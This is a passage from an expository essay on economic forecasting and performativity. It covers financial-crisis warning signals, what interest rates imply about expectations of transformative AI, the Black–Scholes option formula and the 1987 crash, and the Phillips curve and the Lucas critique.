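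A warning that signals a 40% chance of a crisis has a 60% chance of being a false alarm. The counts below come from Greenwood and colleagues, except for the false alarms, which are calculated by subtraction.

| Type of alarm | Country-years with an alarm | Crisis within three years | False alarms | Crises that followed an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75 | 34 (45%) | 41 | 20 of 50 |
| Household | 114 | 42 (37%) | 72 | 21 of 44 |
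| Either | 170 | 61 (36%) | 109 | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 4 | 7 of 44 |
| Either, with looser thresholds | 515 | 103 (20%) | 412 | 41 of 50 |

A regulator can limit false alarms by waiting until businesses and households are both in the zone, but will then miss most crises. With looser thresholds, the regulator would catch 41 of the 50 crises but raise four false alarms for every correct one.

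There is less evidence than the number of alarms suggests. Denmark was in the business zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007, so its one crisis, in 2008, counts as three successes in the third column. The 34 successes for business come from only 20 crises, and several of those were part of the same worldwide crisis. Hindsight may also inflate the results, because the paper sets its thresholds using data from the whole period. With only the data available at each date, the effect shrinks a little for business and by about a fifth for households. The effect also holds without the data after 2000, so it doesn't depend on 2008.

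None of this contradicts Lucas, because the alarms are a poor guide to when a crisis will start. The United States entered the household zone in 2002 and stayed there until 2006. Someone who bet against American housing at the first alarm would have lost money for four years. An estimate that also uses conditions in other countries puts the US chance of a crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006.

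Fama went further than Lucas's argument requires. In his 2013 Nobel lecture, he defined a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable, strong fall, and he said there was no reliable evidence that anyone could predict falls in the stock market. Greenwood, Shleifer and Yang You answered him in 2019 with a study of industries whose share prices had soared. Later returns were not unusually low on average, as Fama would expect, but the chance of a crash was much higher than usual. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong had already reported a result that is harder to reconcile with Fama's view. In 20 countries, bank shares became more likely to crash after credit booms and also earned less on average, so shareholders took more risk for a lower return. They had apparently overlooked the danger, even though the lending figures were public.

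### What regulators could do with it

Lucas compared strong action before a crisis to turning abruptly off the road because an oncoming car might swerve into your lane. Whether that comparison holds depends on how likely the car is to swerve. If 40% of oncoming cars did, drivers would routinely turn off the road.

Greenwood and colleagues compare the costs and benefits of acting on a crisis warning. They assume that a crisis costs one and a half years' worth of GDP in total, because output usually doesn't return to its old path. Suppose that forcing banks to hold more capital would make a coming crisis 30% less severe, but would cost 1% of GDP a year for two years if no crisis was coming. Acting would then save 45% of a year's GDP if the warning was right and lose 2% if it was wrong. At a 40% chance of a crisis, the expected gain is 18% of a year's GDP and the expected loss is 1.2%.

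Given these figures, regulators should act even though most alarms are false. The weak point is the assumed 30%, since the authors acknowledge that nobody has good estimates of how much such measures help. The estimated cost of a crisis may also be too high, since output before a crisis is often above its sustainable level. But the gap between 18 and 1.2 leaves a lot of room for error. They calculate that doing nothing makes sense only if the measure would reduce the severity of a crisis by about 2% or less.

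These calculations assume that the alarm's accuracy is fixed, but it could change once regulators start to use the alarm. Suppose they tighten the rules whenever a country enters the business zone, and this prevents a third of the crises that would have followed. The 34 successes would fall to about 23, and the success rate would fall from 45% to about 30%. A statistician who saw only the new record might conclude that the alarm had become less accurate, even though it had helped regulators prevent crises. If they prevented every crisis, all the alarms would look false, and politicians might reasonably ask why banks had to follow the tighter rules.

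Banks can also make the alarm less useful. If tighter rules depend on measured business debt, banks have a reason to move lending to firms that the statistics don't cover. Measured debt then stays low while the danger remains. This is an instance of the Lucas critique, Lucas's earlier argument about policy and statistical relationships. Such evasion should lead to crises that the alarm misses, whereas successful prevention should lead to alarms that no crisis follows.

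Publication alone doesn't seem to have made the signal less reliable. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe reported in 2002 that rapid growth in credit and asset prices had preceded banking crises in 34 countries, and over the next five years American lenders and regulators let the same pattern develop again. Few of the people who could have stopped it acted on the finding. Since 2008, many governments have adopted limits on the size of mortgages and capital requirements that rise during booms. The study's forecasts stop in 2012, too early to show whether the signal works as well under these rules.

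### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

If prices reflect what investors know, they can serve as forecasts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this idea to transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards. They argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and later in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that investors who expected such AI soon would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

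The derivation starts with a person who is deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for $h$ years at a real rate $y$. At the right rate, she is indifferent:

$$u'(C_t) = \beta^h (1+y)^h \, P \, E_t[u'(C_{t+h})]$$

Here $u'(C)$ is the value to her of one more dollar when she already consumes $C$, and it falls as she gets richer. $\beta$ is slightly below one because she is impatient. $P$ is the probability that money still matters to her in $h$ years. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, note that it stops mattering both if AI kills everyone ("doom") and if AI makes everything abundant ("bliss"), so bond prices can't distinguish between the two. If consumption grows at a steady rate $g$ and her utility has a standard form, the equation simplifies to approximately

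$$y \approx \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

where $\rho$ is her impatience, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses value to her as she gets richer, and $\delta$ is the yearly chance of doom or bliss.

With $\rho$ at 1%, $\gamma$ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If a saver expects growth of 10%, she has little reason to save because she will be much richer later, so a borrower has to offer her 11%. If she expects 2% growth but a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%, because she may not live to be repaid.

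Those figures apply to people who are sure of their forecast, and doubt changes them a lot. A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today at a 3% rate and $4 at 11%. An investor who gives the fast-growth future a 20% chance will value the promise at about $34, equivalent to a rate of 3.7%. So a low long-term rate is good evidence that most investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but little evidence of whether they give it a 20% chance or none.

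Traders also have less reason to correct the price of long-term bonds than the price of a bank's shares. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2040 can bet against the bonds, but her winnings would be worthless if AI brought catastrophe or extreme abundance. She therefore needs other investors to share her view well before then, and she may bear losses for years until they do.

### Who owns the AI

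Economists also disagree about whether rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that the effect depends on the kind of growth people expect. People who expect AI to give them more of what they already buy may save less, but those who expect it to produce something new, such as a drug that adds decades to life, may save more to afford it.

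The distribution of wealth may matter even more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over workers' jobs and that the income from those jobs will go to households in proportion to the wealth they hold when AI arrives. Households then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model with the opposite result, in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go to owners of risky assets while other households, expecting to be poorer, put their savings into safe bonds.

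Economists can therefore derive almost any interest rate from the same expectation about AI, depending on who they think will own it. Fama identified this difficulty in tests of market efficiency. Anyone who infers a forecast from a price also relies on a theory of what investors want, and in this case the theories differ even on whether the expectation should raise or lower interest rates.

### How bonds have reacted to new models

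In a later paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied how investors responded to major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

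Andrews and Farboodi then classed each release as good or bad news about AI progress, according to whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later around it. Yields fell mostly around the good news. In the simple model above, with $\gamma$ at 2, an average release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 points. Because it would be strange for investors to react to faster AI progress by expecting less growth, Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, though they can't tell which is right. These include a shift of wealth away from the households that buy safe bonds, extra saving by the rich, and tax revenues that make government debt safer.

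Thirty dates is a small sample, and many other things moved bond markets in those years. The researchers checked that no three releases drove the result and compared the release dates with those of central-bank meetings and other economic news. But Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose rather than fell after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Investors may expect such models to spread the gains more widely, but nobody has shown that this is what they expect. If the difference is real, the total effect of AI releases on yields is smaller than the 30 dates suggest.

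The large rise in interest rates that Chow and colleagues said to watch for had not appeared by spring 2026. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates. Those expectations may be wrong. Another possible explanation follows from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that information reaches a price only if somebody gains by trading on it. People who work at AI companies may know the most about how fast the technology is improving, but they can profit from that knowledge far more directly by owning shares in their employer than by betting against 30-year bonds.

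## Friedman's test by prediction and the Black–Scholes formula

The investors in economists' theories of prices usually calculate far better than real ones do. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that economists should judge a theory only by how well it predicts the phenomena they built it to explain, and that unrealistic assumptions don't count against it separately. Option pricing theory is a hard case for this rule because traders used it to set some of the prices on which economists then tested it.

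### Leaves and billiards

Friedman asked readers to suppose that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight it could get, given the position of its neighbours. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves grow more densely on the south side of a tree, but less so where something shades that side. Friedman didn't think it mattered that leaves can't think or move around, because the hypothesis is only about where leaves are dense.

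He also described an expert billiard player, whose shots we could predict very well by assuming that he knows the relevant mathematics, measures angles by eye and calculates instantly. We don't have to believe that he does any of this, only that he couldn't be an expert without somehow getting much the same results. In Friedman's view, firms similarly behave as if they knew all their costs and maximised their expected returns, because firms that stray too far from this lose money and shrink. He thought that asking businessmen how they set prices was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long.

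Friedman also used the example of the formula for a body falling in a vacuum. The formula works for a ball dropped from a roof and fails for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. We therefore can't tell from the air pressure whether the air matters, and have to compare the formula's predictions with actual falls.

Paul Samuelson replied to Friedman in 1963 that factual inaccuracy is always a fault in a theory, even if some inaccuracies are worse than others (MacKenzie, *An Engine, Not a Camera*, 2006). He also argued that a theory's assumptions are among its own consequences, since every statement implies itself, so a theory with false assumptions makes some false predictions. Friedman could answer that those predictions concern phenomena the theory isn't meant to cover. But a theorist who can choose which phenomena count can protect almost any theory by leaving out whatever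 it gets wrong.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected in the same year that Friedman used "unrealistic" in several senses. Every description leaves out details, and physicists usefully reason about ideal cases such as frictionless surfaces, but neither practice justifies a premise that is simply false.

Alan Musgrave developed this in 1981 by asking what a physicist means by "assume there is no air resistance". She may mean that air has no noticeable effect on this ball (which Musgrave called a negligibility assumption), that her formula applies only where there is no air (a domain assumption), or that she is ignoring air for now and will add it later (a heuristic assumption). The negligibility assumption is true for a ball falling from a roof, so Friedman was wrong to call it unrealistic. But if she is making a domain assumption and it is false, she can't use the formula.

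Daniel Hausman's objection, from 1992, matters most for forecasting. He compared Friedman's advice to telling the buyer of a used car to take it for a drive and never look under the hood. The buyer wants to know how the car will run on roads and in weather she hasn't tried, and looking under the hood can reveal problems that a short drive wouldn't, such as a worn part. Friedman said that the circumstances in which a theory works are part of the hypothesis, and that scientists revise them with experience. That is reasonable advice for a scientist, who can wait, but less so for someone with money at stake the first time the circumstances change.

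### The price of an option

A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value. Robert C. Merton, a son of the sociologist who described the bank run, supplied the derivation that most economists prefer. For a share that pays no dividend and an option that its owner can use only on the final day, the value is

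$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here $C$ is the value of the call, $S$ the share price today, $K$ the exercise price and $T$ the time left until the option expires, in years. The interest rate on riskless loans is $r$, compounded continuously, and $\sigma$ is the share's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly logarithmic return. $N(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below $x$, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $e$ is about 2.718.

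Suppose the share price and the exercise price are both $100, the option lasts a year, interest is 5% and volatility is 20%. Then $d_1 = 0.07/0.2 = 0.35$ and $d_2 = 0.15$. From a table of the normal distribution, $N(0.35)$ is 0.6368 and $N(0.15)$ is 0.5596. A payment of $100 in a year is worth $95.12 today, so the call is worth

$$100 \times 0.6368 - 95.12 \times 0.5596 = 63.68 - 53.23 = 10.45$$

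A trader can also use the two terms to copy the option. She buys 0.637 of a share for $63.68, borrowing $53.23 and paying the other $10.45 herself. If the share suddenly rises to $101, her holding gains about $0.64 and the call about $0.65. She then increases her holding to 0.655 of a share, and adjusts it again after every later move. If she could do this continuously and at no cost, she would end the year with exactly what the call pays. If the call sold for any price other than $10.45, anyone could then make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper of the call and its copy and selling the more expensive one.

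The share's expected return doesn't appear in the formula. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about volatility will agree on the value of the call, since both can reproduce its payoff at the same cost.

This reasoning assumes that trading is free, that anyone can borrow the full price of a share at the riskless rate, and that nobody pays a penalty for selling borrowed shares. It also assumes that share prices follow a log-normal random walk, meaning that percentage changes (measured in logarithms) are unpredictable, follow a bell curve and build up without sudden jumps. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, describes how far American markets in 1973 were from meeting the trading conditions. Commissions were high, the Federal Reserve's Regulation T prohibited investors from buying shares entirely on credit, and people who sold borrowed shares received little or none of the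 interest on the proceeds. Many financial economists weren't bothered by this. Merton Miller told MacKenzie that people at the University of Chicago took Friedman's view for granted.

### How prices came to fit

The formula did rather badly on Friedman's test at first. Black and Scholes compared it with the records of a broker in New York's small options market and found only an approximate fit, with a bias that depended on how volatile the share was. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973. FH Magazine's *Cboe Global Markets* recounts that Scholes's student Dan Galai tested the formula on the exchange's first six months of trading and found a worse fit than in New York. The mathematician Edward Thorp already had evidence against the theory. According to Black and Scholes, a perfectly hedged position should earn only the riskless rate, but Thorp and Sheen Kassouf had been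 balancing options against shares since the 1960s and regularly earned much more.

Black then started selling sheets of theoretical prices to traders. To use them, traders had to supply a figure for volatility, which nobody can observe directly. They could also run the formula backwards to find the volatility that matches an option's market price, which economists call the implied volatility. If the call in the example sells for $14.23 instead of $10.45, its implied volatility is 30%. All options on one share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, because they depend on the same share's movements over the same period.

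If two options on the same share had implied volatilities of 25% and 20%, a trader could sell the first and buy the second. This trade, called spreading, pushed the two prices towards the values on the sheet. The main test of the formula was whether implied volatilities were equal, so spreading also removed the discrepancies that economists were measuring.

The economist Mark Rubinstein carried out the most thorough early tests, using the exchange's own record of transactions. Even this data was messy. In one case, contracts for the same Polaroid call sold for $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50. A formula that gives one value at a time cannot match all three prices, so Rubinstein used weighted averages. He also dropped trades in the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when he thought special circumstances distorted prices. He had traded options himself, and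 his choices seem sensible, but dropping those trades excluded some of the busiest trading of the day.

On these tests, the fit from 1976 to 1978 was good by the standards of social science, and MacKenzie describes the remaining discrepancies as economically insignificant. The fit was even closer for options on share indices, which exchanges introduced in the early 1980s.

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue that the formula succeeded because traders used it to find mispriced options and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered a pattern that already existed. The theory contributed to some of those changes. The exchange's lawyer recalled that regulators had worried about gambling, and that the worry disappeared once options had a respectable theory behind them. Regulators also exempted professional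 options traders from Regulation T if their shareholdings were close to the hedge given by the formula. These traders could then buy the shares entirely with borrowed money, as Black and Scholes had assumed.

### MacKenzie's grades of performativity

The philosopher J. L. Austin called a statement performative if making it carries out an action, as when someone says "I apologise". MacKenzie applies the word to economics and distinguishes several grades:

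- Generic performativity means that traders, regulators or other people outside universities use a piece of economics.
- Effective performativity means that their use of it changes what happens in the economy.
- Barnesian performativity, which he named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that use of a theory makes the economy more like the theory's description of it.
- Counterperformativity is the reverse, in which use of a theory makes it less accurate.

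Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity resemble self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. MacKenzie preferred new terms partly because a theory can have these effects without anyone believing it. For example, a clerk who prices options with a computer program may never have heard of Black or Scholes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) applies the same grades of performativity to machine learning. Researchers in that field use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that changes the data they later use to judge it.

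The sociologist Healy (2006) warned in *MacKenzie's Engine* that it may be too easy to show that a market "performs" a theory. Markets consist of what people do, so people perform every market in a weak sense, which isn't very interesting. The claim worth testing is the Barnesian one, that using a theory makes the market behave more as the theory describes.

MacKenzie also rejects the opposite extreme, that option prices would have come to match any formula proposed by famous enough professors. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published a formula that gave half the right value. The call in the example would then sell for about $5.23. A trader could buy it, sell 0.637 of a borrowed share for $63.68, lend out $53.23 and keep the remaining $5.22. She could cover everything she owed at the end of the year by adjusting her position as the share price moved. People who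 sold options at the mistaken price would keep losing money to traders like her until they gave up the formula.

### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. Futures on the S&P 500, a broader index, fell by 29%. If volatility is 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3%, so the fall in futures was more than twenty times that. MacKenzie cites Jackwerth and Rubinstein's calculation that such a fall has a probability of $10^{-160}$ under the log-normal assumption.

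One suspect was portfolio insurance, an application of option theory. A pension fund that wants to limit its losses can buy put options, which give it the right to sell shares at a fixed price. With portfolio insurance, the fund instead copies the put by selling shares or futures as prices fall and buying them back as prices rise. Using the figures from the example, a fund protecting 100 shares at $100 each for a year would start with about 64 shares and keep the rest of its money in safe loans. It would cut its holding to 43 shares if the price suddenly fell to $90, and to 22 if it fell to $80.

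Option theory assumes that a trader can do this without affecting the price. That is roughly true for one small fund, but many large funds following the same rule must all sell into a falling market. Their sales push the price down further, and the rule then requires them to sell more. If this happened in 1987, use of the theory helped cause a price movement that the theory treated as practically impossible, which would be a case of counterperformativity.

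The evidence for this is mixed. Burr's *Nobel Winning Strategy Criticized* reports that Bruce Jacobs, an investment manager, blamed the crash on portfolio insurance. Futures fell further than shares, as they would if insured funds were selling futures heavily, but selling by other frightened investors could have had the same effect. Share prices also fell steeply in countries where few funds used portfolio insurance. MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. If it contributed little, the log-normal assumption failed simply because it had always been wrong about large falls.

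Option prices have not fitted the formula since. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* describes the new pattern in S&P 500 options, in which puts with low exercise prices have higher implied volatilities than calls with high ones. Traders call this the skew. With the share at $100, a one-year put with an exercise price of $80 is worth about $0.69 if volatility is 20% and about $2.56 if it is 30%, so an investor who wants protection only against a crash may pay several times what the formula suggests from the volatility of ordinary options. Rubinstein (1994) wrote in *Implied Binomial Trees* that the formula had become increasingly unreliable in the markets where one would expect it to work best.

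Traders had learned that a price can fall too fast for anyone to adjust a hedge. But MacKenzie notes that the skew is larger than actual departures from the log-normal pattern can explain. He tentatively suggests that it is a collective defence by traders, many of whom had nearly gone bankrupt in the crash. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require traders to act together, is that each seller of crash protection charges extra for the risk of a loss she can't hedge.

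They kept using the formula in adapted form, though, and option theory still shapes how they talk about prices and how their software works. After the crash, the formula was still performative in MacKenzie's generic sense but no longer in his Barnesian sense.

### Would prices have fitted anyway?

Trading became cheaper and options markets grew quickly in the years when the fit improved. Fixed commissions for American stockbrokers ended in May 1975, and by the end of 1977 investors could trade listed options on 217 shares (Rubinstein, 1979, *An Economic Evaluation of Organized Options Markets*). If a trade costs $0.50, nobody will correct a price that is wrong by $0.40, but if it costs $0.10, somebody will. Prices may have approached their correct values for this reason alone, and the formula may simply have described those values well.

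Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, gives some support to this view. He finds that trading jumped after 1973 without a similar break in every aspect of pricing, and that the model refined methods traders already used. He credits the boom in trading mainly to the exchange itself and secondarily to the model.

Cheap trading corrects some prices without the Black–Scholes formula. In the example, a call must cost $4.88 more than a put with the same exercise price, whatever the volatility, because buying the call and selling the put has the same result as buying the share and borrowing $95.12. Traders can enforce that relationship with simple arithmetic. Equal implied volatilities, however, are correct only if share prices move roughly as the formula assumes. Traders therefore had to accept that assumption, or at least trade as if they did, before they would see a difference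 in implied volatility as a mistake.

The period after 1987 is the best evidence against the rival explanation. The market for index options was large and active, yet prices fit the formula less well, so cheap trading and deep markets are evidently not enough to produce Black–Scholes prices. But the period also counts against a simple version of MacKenzie and Millo's account, because traders were still using the formula when prices moved away from it.

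Most likely, lower costs let traders remove small discrepancies, and the formula influenced which differences they regarded as discrepancies. The two causes are hard to separate because the exemption from Regulation T, which reduced traders' costs, depended on the formula. The size of the formula's own effect remains uncertain without a comparison such as whether, after Black began to sell his sheets, prices improved faster for the shares they covered than for other shares.

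### What the good fit proved

Friedman's billiard player doesn't consult a physics book, and the balls would roll the same way if nobody had written one. Good predictions of his shots are therefore evidence about him and the balls. Some options traders in Chicago, by contrast, carried sheets of prices calculated with the Black–Scholes formula, so when their own prices matched the sheets, this was partly evidence that they had used them. Friedman mentioned in a footnote that observers in the social sciences interact with what they observe, but he didn't think this made economics fundamentally different from physics.

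The fit still showed that traders could use the formula for years without steadily losing money, which they could not have done with a formula that gave half the right value. In this respect the Black–Scholes price was close to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that matches the outcome it produces once people have reacted to it. While share prices moved fairly smoothly, the formula's users had little reason to abandon it. But a formula that allowed for rare crashes might have lasted just as well, and a decade without a crash gave economists little chance to tell which was right.

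Economists could have tested the formula against evidence that option traders had done less to shape. The formula assumes that share prices follow a log-normal distribution, and decades of share prices were available from before it existed. In October 1929 the Dow fell by more than 11% on each of two successive days, which is almost impossible under that assumption at ordinary levels of volatility. In the 1960s the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had proposed a model in which extreme movements were much more frequent. Many financial economists resisted it because it would have made their standard statistical methods unusable.

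So in this case it was a mistake not to test the assumption separately. The old share prices showed that the formula greatly underestimated the risk of a very large fall, although they couldn't show when the next crash would come or how traders would price options afterwards. Comparing the formula with option prices from the calm years before 1987 could not reveal this underestimate, because the traders who set those prices were largely ignoring the same risk.

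## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Option prices moved closer to the Black–Scholes formula while traders were using it. By contrast, many economists believe that the Phillips curve, a statistical relation between unemployment and inflation, broke down because governments tried to use it. Robert Lucas turned this belief into a general argument about forecasting the effects of policy. Most economists accept the argument in principle, but they have had surprising trouble finding evidence for it in data.

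### A menu for governments

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared British unemployment with wage growth from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages grew faster when unemployment was low. The usual explanation is that employers who are short of workers offer higher wages and then raise their prices to cover the cost. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow applied the idea to American prices in 1960. They guessed that stable prices would require unemployment of 5–6%, and that reducing unemployment to 3% might mean inflation of 4–5% a year. They called this conditional forecast a menu, but warned that it might change over time.

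American data from the 1960s fit the idea well. *Friedman 1968 at 50* (Cochrane, 2018) plots the data available to economists by 1968, which show that inflation had risen as unemployment fell. Large forecasting models had included a similar relation since the 1950s, and simulations of permanently higher inflation in these models produced permanently lower unemployment.

Milton Friedman attacked this conclusion in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1967. He had already outlined his argument in public, as *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (2018) points out. Edmund Phelps independently made much the same argument.

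Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, objected that Phillips hadn't distinguished money wages from real wages, meaning what the money will buy. Suppose everyone expects stable prices and the central bank creates more money. Firms can charge more, so they offer higher pay to attract staff. Workers still expect stable prices, so they think the offers are better than they are and take more jobs. When they notice that prices have risen, they ask for more pay, and firms lose their reason for the extra hiring. Unemployment then returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, which depends on things like how hard it is to learn about vacancies and how much it costs to move.

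A government can therefore reduce unemployment only with inflation that people don't expect, and it has to keep raising inflation to stay ahead of their expectations. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022) adds that even the temporary gain is dubious, because a worker doesn't benefit from being tricked into a job he would otherwise have turned down.

Friedman's best example was Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75% a year. When the government cut inflation to about 45%, wages kept rising faster than prices and unemployment jumped. Anyone using a Phillips curve drawn for stable prices would have expected an enormous boom at 45% inflation.

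### What happened in the 1970s

The official annual averages for the United States show how the relation changed:

| Year | Unemployment | Rise in consumer prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1971 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Unemployment and inflation were both higher in 1975 than in any year of the 1960s. Twelve-month inflation reached 12% in December 1974 and more than 14% in March 1980, according to *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015). Economists called the combination of high inflation and high unemployment stagflation.

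Textbooks treat this as a vindication of Friedman and Phelps. *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address* quotes one that calls their argument "a remarkable triumph of economic reasoning". But the figures for 1975 and 1980 are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because oil prices rose enormously in 1973–74 and again in 1979–80. The figures for 1971 are better evidence, because the first oil shock was still two years away. Unemployment was closer to its 1961 level than to its 1969 level, yet prices rose more than four times as fast as in 1961.

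Workers and firms only had to notice rising prices to behave as Friedman predicted, even if they had never heard of the Phillips curve. The curve could have made itself wrong as a forecast only if governments believed it and chose higher inflation because of it.

### Lucas's argument

A conference organiser asked Lucas to survey the evidence on the Phillips curve, and he had drafted his paper by April 1973, before the first oil shock. He therefore did not write it to explain the oil-shock years, although it came out in 1976, when readers were looking for an explanation of them.

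In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas starts with the way economists normally forecast the effects of a policy. They describe the economy by an equation

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$ (output and employment, for example), $x_t$ stands for policy and other outside influences, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The parameters $\theta$ describe how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend. Economists estimate $\theta$ from past data, put in the policy they are considering and calculate what follows.

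This works only if $\theta$ stays the same under the new policy. But people decide how much to spend, invest or charge partly by forecasting what the government will do. Let $\lambda$ stand for the policy regime, the rule by which the government sets $x_t$. The correct equation is then

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

A new policy rule changes the economy directly through $x_t$ and indirectly through $\theta$. Economists who leave out the indirect effect will mispredict what the rule does, even if they estimated the old $\theta$ perfectly. To avoid this, they need structural parameters, which stay the same when the policy regime changes.

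Suppose output rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

$$y_t = 0.5\,(\pi_t - \pi^e_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the percentage by which output exceeds normal, $\pi_t$ is inflation, and $\pi^e_t$ is the inflation people expected. For many years inflation has varied randomly around an average of 2%, so people expect 2%. An economist who fits a line to these years finds

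$$y_t = 0.5\,\pi_t - 1$$

The line fits perfectly, and it implies that 6% inflation will raise output by $0.5 \times 6 - 1 = 2$ percentage points. The government adopts a policy of 6% inflation, but once people expect 6%, the gain is $0.5 \times (6 - 6) = 0$. The coefficient of 0.5 was structural, but the $-1$ was minus half of expected inflation, so it became $-3$ when people came to expect 6%.

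The forecast may still come true for a while. If inflation surprises people in the first year, the government gets its two points. If expected inflation then closes half its remaining gap with actual inflation each year, the gain falls to one point, then a half, then a quarter. To keep getting two points, the government must keep inflation four points above what people expect. If people always expect last year's rate, inflation must be 6% in the first year, 10% in the second and 14% in the third.

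In Lucas's own model the slope can change too. A seller who sees the price of her product rise can't tell whether demand for it has increased or all prices are going up. She attributes part of the rise to demand and produces more. The share she attributes to demand is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of individual prices around the general price level and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, $w$ is one half. If an erratic policy triples $\sigma^2$, $w$ falls to one quarter, and the same surprise in prices raises output by half as much.

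Lucas tested this in 1973 by comparing 18 countries. Argentina and Paraguay, where total spending was by far the most volatile, had almost no trade-off between inflation and output. This fits the theory, but two countries are very little evidence, and they differed from the others in many ways besides monetary policy.

Economists had tried to test Friedman's claim by adding past inflation to their equations and checking whether the combined effect of current and past inflation on output was zero. It never was, so they concluded that a lasting trade-off existed. Lucas showed that this test could not determine whether one did. If inflation tends to persist from one year to the next, people use last year's rate to forecast this year's. Suppose they expect 40% of any change in inflation to carry over. With the same 0.5 coefficient, the fitted equation has an apparent long-run slope of $0.5 \times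 (1 - 0.4) = 0.3$. According to that equation, four points of extra inflation would raise output permanently by 1.2 points, but the true long-run gain is still zero.

### What people have to know

The zero in these examples depends on rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are right on average, given what they know and the policy in force, though individual forecasts can be wrong. John Muth introduced the idea in 1961. Lucas claimed only that economists can predict how people will react when both understand the rule the government is following. He denied that people could work out a new policy instantly.

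Many Keynesian economists, who thought governments could stabilise the economy by managing total spending, found even this unrealistic. Franco Modigliani thought ordinary people would respond much more to an announced tax cut than to news about growth in the money supply. Lawrence Klein, who had built several of the models Lucas was criticising, wanted to measure expectations with surveys of consumers and firms and then study how those expectations changed. This would address Lucas's criticism without assuming that people forecast well. By 1974, his colleagues had already added survey measures to one of his models.

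Another objection is that rational expectations undermine Lucas's own remedy, which is to compare the effects of alternative rules. People who forecast rationally should consider that the government might change its rule, so an economist can't treat the change as something nobody considered. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits this point to Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, and proposes modelling the government's choice of policy as well. The objection seems fair, but if a model explains everything the government does, economists have little scope to advise it.

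The critique applies much less to short-term forecasts. Lucas noticed that practising forecasters didn't treat $\theta$ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often and adjusted them after a run of errors. A forecaster in the 6% example who did the same would forecast two points of extra output, see the gain disappear and lower her next forecast. Her forecasts for the coming quarter might soon be good again, but she would not have warned the government that the policy would fail.

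### Consumption and tax credits

Lucas gave two other examples that don't involve exploiting a Phillips curve. In one, households base their spending on the income they expect over the long run, which Friedman called permanent income. Economists can't observe that expectation, so they estimate how spending varies with current and past income.

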